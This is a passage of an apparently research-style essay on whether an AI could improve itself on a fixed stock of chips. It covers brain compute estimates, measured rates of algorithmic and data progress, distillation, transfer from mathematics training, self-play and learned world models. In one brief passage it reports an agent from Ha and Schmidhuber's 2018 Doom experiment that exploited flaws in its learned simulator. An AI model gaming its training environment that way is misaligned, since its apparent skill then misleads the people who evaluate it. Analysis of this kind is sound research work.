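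This dispute doesn't much affect the hypothesis, because a large AI company has enough hardware either way. If the critics are right, a brain-like AI needs something like 100 to 1,000 processors instead of one, and the company in the example has 100,000. The outcome would matter a great deal to a government trying to control who can run such a system.

Byrnes's main doubt is that researchers might never discover some principle that makes the brain efficient, and might instead build a general intelligence that makes up for it with thousands of times as much computation. When he wrote, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was that an AI on a par with people would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration, or about 3,600 gaming cards. The hardware requirement therefore depends on which program people find. Byrnes reports that neuroscientists have dozens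 of conflicting theories about how the cortex works, and that none has produced a simulation with practical uses.

### Physical limits and practical ones

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 20-watt machine could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erased eight bits, the machine could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s. The multiplying circuits in current chips erase many more bits per FLOP, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

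Carlsmith doesn't treat these figures as a strict limit on what a brain could do, because in theory a computer can perform complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Present chips are also far from these figures. An RTX 4090 draws about 450 watts at full load, which works out to roughly 5 × 10^-12 joules per FLOP, nearly two billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

Bremermann's limit, named after the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann, is more remote still. It combines the energy contained in matter with quantum theory to give a maximum rate of processing:

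*mc*²/*h* ≈ 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram

where *m* is the computer's mass, *c* the speed of light and *h* Planck's constant. No foreseeable computer will come near it.

A program confined to existing chips will run into the limits of their design long before either of these, usually starting with memory. The RTX 4090 can perform 83 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. If a program performs only two operations on each byte it reads, the card manages 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 2.4 percent of its top speed. Programmers can get more total work from the card by reusing each byte for many calculations, for instance by running many copies of a model at once, but this doesn't make any one copy run faster.

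A lack of memory has already limited brain simulations. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connection strengths in his model, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which took extra computation.

Researchers disagree about how much these practical limits matter. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist, argues that a silicon chip could not pack in computation as densely as the brain does, because it would overheat and be too hard to manufacture. This is an argument only against a brain-sized computer, since a data centre can spread the same work over many chips. In FirstMark's podcast debate *The End of GPU Scaling?*, he adds that the overhead of moving data leaves little room to improve processors.

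His opponent in the debate, Dan Fu of the AI company Together AI, replies that software leaves much of each chip's capacity unused. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Fu's view that designing software and hardware together could bring the next tenfold gain. A company already using 40 percent of its chips' capacity could gain at most a factor of 2.5 by keeping them busier, and would need better algorithms for the rest.

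### How much room software has left

Forethought tries to estimate how far algorithms and data could improve before reaching "effective limits", where software can get no more out of the same computation. It measures this distance in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. It starts from a future AI that can do all the research at an AI company, and assumes that training this AI would take 10^28 FLOP. Human lifetime learning takes 10^24 FLOP, which is four orders of magnitude less. Allowing for uncertainty about both numbers, Forethought puts the gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

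It then asks how far human learning itself falls short of the limits:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Much more experience for a brain of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending the traits of the ablest people | 3 to 10 times |
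| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures together gives a gain of about 7,000-fold, and multiplying the high ones gives about 10^14, a range of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the top of the range to 10 orders of magnitude, partly because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between the AI and human learning brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so at that rate the total would equal 6 to 16 years of progress from software alone. This estimate does not cover how quickly AI researchers could make those gains.

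The first item in the table has the widest range and a weak basis. It relies on the Chinchilla scaling laws, which researchers derived from language models. Under these laws, training is most efficient with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If each synapse counts as a parameter and each second of life as one piece of data, the brain has 10^14 parameters and only 10^9 pieces of data. The laws then imply that a smaller network with far more experience could match the brain with about 30,000 times less computation. But Byrnes thinks the cortex learns too differently for the laws to apply even approximately. Without this item, the range for improving on human learning falls from 4–14 orders of magnitude to 3–9, before any correction for overlap.

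Forethought admits that much of the estimate is guesswork. It also notes that the gains would be far larger than any on record. The best example it found was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Several items in the estimate also depend on better data, which an AI could not necessarily produce by rewriting its code. Forethought cites Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

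The hypothesis could be true even if most of this room for improvement went unused. If a human brain uses about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime, an AI company with 10^26 FLOP available for training could use a learning method a hundred times less efficient than the brain's and still train a system to human level. If the true figure is 10^26, the company's method would have to be as efficient as the brain's.

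## How much better software has gained from the same computation

Forethought's estimate is of how far software might improve in theory, and the record since 2012 is a better guide to how fast it improves. Nearly every study has found rapid gains, usually several-fold a year. But part of the measured gain came from larger training runs, better data, and the use of larger models to help train smaller ones. A company with a fixed supply of chips could not count on all of these.

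### How researchers measure software progress

Researchers measure software progress by how much the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls over time. If one model needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain test score and another model a year later needs 2 × 10^24, software has become five times as efficient. "Software" here includes training data as well as algorithms, although many papers call the whole gain algorithmic progress.

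A company can also use the gain to build a better model. Anson Ho (2026), in an essay for Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, explains this through effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training computation

If software becomes five times as efficient, a training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model as good as the old software would have produced with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

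One of the two main ways to estimate the gain is to draw a trend line. Researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less computation than any before them, and measure how quickly the required computation falls. Few models qualify, so the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 5^12, or about 244 million times.

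The other way is to fit a statistical model to data on many AI systems, relating their capability to computation and release date. This requires a measure of capability that works for years, but most tests become too easy much sooner. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues solved this problem by placing AI models and tests on one numerical scale, even when the models had been run on different tests. They then estimated how much of the rise in capability came from larger training runs and how much from better software.

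A statistical model can give the wrong answer if its equation is wrong. In an earlier study, Ho assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which he now calls "clearly false". The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Both methods also depend on the AI models that companies happened to build, and outsiders often have to guess how much computation those models used.

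### Estimates of the yearly gain

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), the best-known early estimate, found that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The study covered only pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also arrived at a factor of three.

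Later estimates are mostly higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates how much less computation later models need to catch up with earlier ones. Scher's trend lines through models from 2023 to 2025 give gains of 16 to 60 times a year, though his overall guess is 20. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers used a lot of computation to compensate for inefficient software. This objection is serious because the hypothesis depends on how fast the best software improves.

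| Estimate | Central figure per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

Ho's figure of 10 is a best guess that covers all training computation, including the stages after pretraining. He thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the true figure falls within the range, and admits that his guess might change from day to day.

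Small differences in the yearly rate become very large when they compound. Over five years on fixed chips, software that improves threefold a year becomes about 240 times as efficient (3^5). At sixfold a year the gain is about 7,800, and at tenfold it is 100,000. The company imagined earlier takes about 29 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. After five years, it could train an equally good model in about three hours at the threefold rate, five minutes at sixfold and 25 seconds at tenfold. If it still trained for 29 days, it would get a model that today's software would need between 2.4 × 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP to match.

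The highest of these totals is five orders of magnitude, below Forethought's lower estimate of six for the room left to improve. But the uncertainty is very large, since compounding the low and high ends of Ho's range for five years gives gains from 32 times to about 300 million times.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used the same amount of training computation as its GPT-3 of 2020, but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Ho calculates that this implies a gain of two to five times a year. Because the two models used the same computation, the comparison is close to a direct test, and it is good evidence that better software gets more from the same computation, at least on MMLU.

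### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

Ho finds the high estimates suspicious because OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. If software had become ten times as efficient each year, the software behind DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as the software behind GPT-2.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the source of the gains. They took a small, modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components saved less than half of the computation.

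The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains together predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as its pre-2017 predecessors, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

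Most of the missing gain appeared when they trained larger models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time. For both designs, the error in predicting text followed the rule

*L* − *L*₀ = *AC*^(−*α*)

where *L* is the model's average error, *L*₀ is the part of it that no model could remove, *C* is the training computation, and *A* and *α* are constants for each design. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore removes about 19 percent of the Transformer's avoidable error, but only about 14 percent of the LSTM's.

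The Transformer's advantage grows as a result. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. (An earlier version of the paper, which Ho quotes, gave 6.3 and 26.) The Transformer is thus a scale-dependent innovation, a software advance whose benefit grows with training computation.

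Gundlach and colleagues identified one other large gain that depends on scale, which came from dividing computation better between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan had recommended very large models. With 10^22 FLOP, its rule gives a model of about 40 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. Under the later Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the same computation would train a model of about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. The gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule increases as training runs get larger.

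They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain since 2012 | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Change from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The Transformer and the better division together account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale so that gains that multiply can be added.

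The yearly rate of progress therefore depends on which design it is measured against. Suppose companies had invented nothing after the modern Transformer and had only trained larger ones every year. Their software would have seemed to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Without more chips, growth from scaling up an old invention would mostly stop.

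These results rest on extrapolating the curves by a factor of more than 10,000 beyond the experiments, which used at most about 10^18 FLOP. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent can move the total to as little as 485 or as much as about 36,000. Ho finds the argument persuasive but does not want to rely too heavily on one paper. He also notes that capabilities kept improving over the year before his essay without much growth in training computation, which scale dependence cannot easily explain.

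A large AI company could also gain more with fixed chips than the experiment might suggest. If it already trains models with 10^26 FLOP, it immediately gets the full benefit of a new scale-dependent algorithm at that scale. It would miss only the extra benefit of making later runs larger.

Forethought researcher Tom Davidson uses this point to argue that the usual estimates need only a small correction. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026, it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, so the new ones seem to be

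10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3 times as efficient.

But the new algorithms had the advantage of a larger run. To see what they would do on fixed chips, the company should train a model with them on the old budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is

(2.5 × 10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5 times.

Over five years, a yearly gain of 3.3 would compound to about 410, and a gain of 2.5 to about 98. Keeping the chips fixed would therefore reduce the company's total gain by a factor of about four, a substantial loss, though most of the progress, counted in doublings, would remain. The correction is small because the company compares its new algorithms with those of the previous year. Gundlach and colleagues compare modern software with a design from 2012, so their total includes a decade of growth in training runs.

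Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, which would keep the error small. But he is guessing about their methods, and nobody outside can check his conclusion until the companies publish results from running new algorithms with old compute budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future. Both publications are mainly about whether software progress could speed itself up, which also depends on the returns to research effort.

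### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He notes that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, programming and other skills that tests measure. Millidge based his argument on his experience in the field and suggested an experiment that could settle the question.

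Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran a similar experiment in 2026, described in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published method of building and training a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. With 10^19 FLOP, newer text made training 12 times as efficient over the whole period, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using the newest of both improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

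That rate is far below most estimates from trend lines and statistical models. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives a similar figure of about 1.6 times a year for algorithms alone, with data and model size held constant. At either rate, five years on fixed chips would multiply efficiency by only about ten, instead of 240 or 100,000.

These low figures probably miss some of the progress. Patel and Han tested only pretraining, and their models were too small to benefit fully from improvements that help more at larger scales. Their public text collections also leave out the private and artificial data that companies now use. On the other hand, Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor material too.

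How far data gains support the hypothesis depends on where the data comes from. An AI could improve a collection of existing text without new chips by removing bad pages, training small models on the rest and keeping whatever works. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that automated researchers could speed up this work, Patel and Han report. But most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting within a fixed archive are limited.

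AI companies also buy new data from people. Millidge estimated in 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from labelling data for large AI companies. They pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions, answers and examples of their reasoning. An AI that improved only by rewriting its code would have to produce equally useful material itself.

### Computation that the estimates leave out

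Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of a model called BERT and used about 3 percent as much training computation. The apparent gain of more than 30 times excludes the computation used to train BERT. If BERT took 100 units, the first working copy of DistilBERT took 103, including the 3 for its own training.

A company with a fixed stock of chips has to use them both to train the large model and to distill it into a smaller one. Distillation is still valuable because later copies take less computation to train and run. But Ho points out that it does not let a company reach higher capabilities with the largest training run its chips can already support. Similarly, when a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the computation used to write that text has to be counted too.

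Other improvements move computation from training to use. The clearest example was reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as models without this reasoning would have done with about ten times as much training computation. However, reasoning models need much more computation for each answer, and that computation has to come from the same chips.

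### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Some of the strongest recent evidence comes from Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, who published figures on December 4, 2026 showing how the company's Claude models have improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that set performance records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, which he thinks has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress.

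The company in the example would have enough hardware to train most of the Claude models of 2026, if it had Anthropic's software and data. Many outsiders had assumed that leading models needed much more computation. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. But Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong user, replied that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

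*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also shows why measurements of pretraining alone can miss a lot of progress. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code by rewarding good results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests.

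*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Since early 2026, however, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 to 2025, as *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates. Measures of overall capability did not speed up nearly as much, so the apparent rate of software progress depends heavily on the measure used.

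Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article that describes his post in detail. Such a company would not need ever-larger final runs, but it would still need chips for experiments and for generating artificial data, which the finished model's training total does not include. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

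## Whether theory and internal simulation can replace observation

Much of the software progress since 2012 depended on data that people wrote, measured or checked. An AI with only its own reasoning would need a substitute for that data. Under the hypothesis, its skill in mathematics and code might carry over to every other field, or it might build a simulated world and learn from that.

### Whether skill in mathematics and code spreads to other fields

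Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on mathematics problems alone. They did this in two ways. With reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and earned a reward whenever the final answer was right. With imitation, it learned to copy correct solutions from a larger model. They then tested both versions on mathematics and on other tasks:

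| Test | Score before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

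Reinforcement learning helped on every test in the table, but the gain outside mathematics ranged from 55 points in planning to less than one in following instructions. Scores in medicine, where the answer often depends on knowing a fact, rose by less than three points. Imitation worked about as well for science and planning but made the model much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested more than 20 existing models.

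The effect also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other declined.

Cheng and colleagues think this happens because reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from the Qwen model before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, and only 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16. Some of those strategies may not have been new, since the original model might have used them if more answers had been collected. If another task needs a strategy that mathematics training discourages,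 the model gets worse at that task.

Some results suggest that training can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. More commonly, especially in mathematics, the trained model solved more problems than the original on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts.

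*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training a model on mathematics improves its puzzle-solving but often harms its programming. Some apparent losses are only formatting problems, as when a model trained on code laid out its answers in ways the tests could not read. Overall, mathematics training seems to help a model use what it has already learned, and it would do much less for a system that had learned nothing about the world.

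### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did without human-written problems altogether. Their system is a language model that invents programming puzzles and then solves them. Each round works as follows:

1. The model writes a short program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program to find the correct output, and rejects programs that fail, look unsafe or give different outputs on different runs.
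3. The model solves puzzles made from these programs. It has to predict an output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. The computer checks the answers, and the model learns from the results both as a solver and as an inventor of puzzles.

The reward for inventing a puzzle that the model sometimes solves is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. If the model solves the puzzle in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75. There is no reward for puzzles that the model always or never solves, because it can learn little from them. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

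Two versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with this method improved at mathematics without practising on mathematics problems. The general version's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 27.5 to 38.4 percent, and the programming version's rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent. Six models trained on programming problems that people had selected gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

That comparison makes Absolute Zero look better than it was. Four of the six models started from a version of Qwen that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions and that scored 37.0 in mathematics. The other two started from the same programming version of Qwen as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, while Absolute Zero gained 15.2. Inventing puzzles therefore produced more transfer, but Absolute Zero's final score was only about two points higher than the instruction-tuned model's.

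The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. Both versions had already learned from a huge amount of human text, and the method worked better on models that were initially more capable. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points overall and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. Llama 3.1-8B, a weaker model, gained only 3.2. The main tests covered only programming and mathematics, so the experiment provides little evidence about fields where a computer can't check the answers.

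### Famous proofs and weaker results elsewhere

AI made much larger advances in mathematics during 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the solutions of certain hard problems (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). A proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, in November. AI has had similar success with theoretical physics problems that have a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations.

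Results are weaker on physical tasks and on tasks where nobody has stated exactly what counts as success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades software changes by whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1 percent.

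Nobody has matched these tasks for difficulty, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Systems built for robots can also do much better on a narrow job. One humanoid running Google DeepMind's robotics models picked and packed car parts with 96 percent success, according to the company's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Still, mathematical ability has clearly not carried over in full to physical control. AI can now prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but one of the best general models fails in almost two-fifths of its attempts to control a simulated body.

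### Why AlphaZero could learn from simulated games

Mathematics suits AI partly because a system can try any number of formal proofs and get exact feedback on each one. Board games have the same advantage and provide the best example of a machine that learned without outside data.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, mastered chess, Go and shogi without studying any human games. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and suggests promising moves. The program uses these suggestions to search through possible continuations before it moves. It plays games against itself, then adjusts the network to predict the winners and the moves that the search rated highest, which improves later searches.

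The rules of chess are exact, so every game that AlphaZero simulated was a real game of chess. The program also generated games quickly, playing 44 million in nine hours on about 5,000 specialised chips. At an hour per game, two people playing without a break would need about 5,000 years to play that many. The rules also determine who has won, so AlphaZero did not need a separate way to measure success.

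Few problems outside games and mathematics have all these advantages. A pharmaceutical company has no exact rules for how a human body will respond to a new drug, and an hour of accurate simulation may cost far more than an hour of experiment. To use AlphaZero's method in such a field, an AI would first have to learn the rules.

### Learning the rules from recordings

A system can practise inside a learned world model much as AlphaZero practised with the rules of chess. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of its environment.

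*World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, popularised the term "world model", according to Google's *Ask a Techspert*. In one experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber used a version of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. They recorded 10,000 rounds with random actions, trained a network to predict how the game continued, and then trained an agent entirely inside those predictions.

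One of Ha and Schmidhuber's agents survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the simulation but only 193 in the actual game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. The agent had found movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing but did not work on the monsters in the game. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulation less predictable, these tricks stopped working there too. An agent trained in that version survived for 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the game. Only tests in the actual game could show which simulation was better.

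Later systems have learned models of much richer worlds. A 2023 version of Dreamer, which also trains inside its own world model, was the first system to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a specially designed series of lessons. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent in the experiment did this within 100 million steps of play. Those steps took place in the game itself, so Dreamer had a great deal of direct observation.

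*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The recordings were used to train a world model, and the agent practised inside that model without entering the actual game until its final test. It found diamonds in only 0.7 percent of 1,000 hour-long test games, but finding one takes a skilled human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29 percent of games. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model, which only imitated the recorded players, made one in 11 percent. Practice inside the simulation therefore added skill beyond what imitation provided.

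Hafner and colleagues also had a person attempt 16 tasks inside the simulated Minecraft, who completed 14. However, the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change.

Another of their experiments shows where the model's knowledge came from. Minecraft has two other regions, the Nether and the End, that look very different from the ordinary landscape. A model trained on videos of all the regions, but with data on the player's controls only from the ordinary landscape, could still predict the effects of actions elsewhere, with 76 to 80 percent of the accuracy gained from having all the control data. But a model trained without any video of the Nether simulated it poorly. Knowledge of the controls carried over to other regions, but the model could not work out what a region was like without having seen it.

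Google's Genie systems generate worlds that people can explore, without a conventional game engine. The latest version, announced in October, has sound and more advanced physics (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan got access in November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). According to Popular AI's *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026), Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time. These changes may not matter to a designer, but an AI that used such a world to plan a building could draw false conclusions.

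### Why a general agent needs a model of its world

A system might seem able to avoid these errors by reacting sensibly to whatever happens, without any world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain conditions it can't. Their theorem assumes that:

- the world has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
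- the probability that an action leads to a particular result never changes;
- the agent sees the complete state of the world and does not choose its actions at random;
- for any goal made up of at most *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

Any such agent contains a world model, because an observer can work out the probabilities from its choices. The observer offers the agent two goals that it can't pursue together. The agent's first action reveals which one it has the better chance of achieving. By changing the goals and repeating the test, the observer can estimate how likely each action is to produce each result. If *P* is a true probability and *P̂* the estimate, then

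|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

Suppose an agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps, so *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1. If an action works half the time, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.075. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, the maximum error falls to 0.0075. Longer plans therefore require a more accurate model. The theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If an outcome occurs once in a thousand attempts, the maximum error for the 101-step agent is about 0.005, nearly five times the true probability.

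Richens and colleagues exempt agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, which don't need a world model. Their result also assumes that an agent sees the complete state of its environment, which no agent does in the real world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random, although the model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate.

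The theorem doesn't cover how an agent gets its model. But the same laws of physics apply to a slippery floor and a non-slippery one, so to plan well on both, a robot has to find out which one it is on. Richens and colleagues conclude that when an agent can't get an accurate model, it will have to keep learning as it acts, and that the speed of its interaction with the environment limits this learning. Faster software would not remove that limit.

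The agent doesn't necessarily need a body to interact with the world. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that it needs grounding, meaning that its symbols have a consistent connection to something outside them. In Absolute Zero, the computer that runs each program provides this connection for the model's statements about code. Ma and Narayanan think an AI that browses the internet, writes programs and asks a person for help could meet the requirement. It would not need its own robots or laboratories, but it would still be observing the world through websites and the person helping it.

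### How much a reasoner could learn from very little

Yudkowsky makes the best-known case for learning from very little data in *That Alien Message* (2008). In his story, a civilisation of extremely intelligent people receives a slow series of images from outside its universe, works out the physics of the senders' world and eventually gains influence there. He also says that an ideal reasoner watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though he does not claim that it would already prefer the theory to Newton's.

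This claim has some merit. Each bit of evidence can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities. A colour image of a million pixels takes up 24 million bits, while a simple physical law may need only a few hundred bits to describe. Three frames therefore have far more capacity than the reasoner needs to identify such a law.

But most of those bits are of little use for this purpose. Finzi and colleagues estimate that more than 99 percent of the information in one collection of small images is random detail that a model with limited computing power cannot learn to predict. The two theories also make nearly identical predictions here. Near the Earth's surface, the corrections from general relativity are smaller than one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is less than a nanometre, or about a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers a millimetre. The ideal reasoner could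 think of general relativity because it is mathematically simple, but could not confirm it from the video.

Yudkowsky assumes unlimited computing time, as he does in his argument about complexity. In practice, more observations often save computation by ruling out explanations the system would otherwise have to explore.

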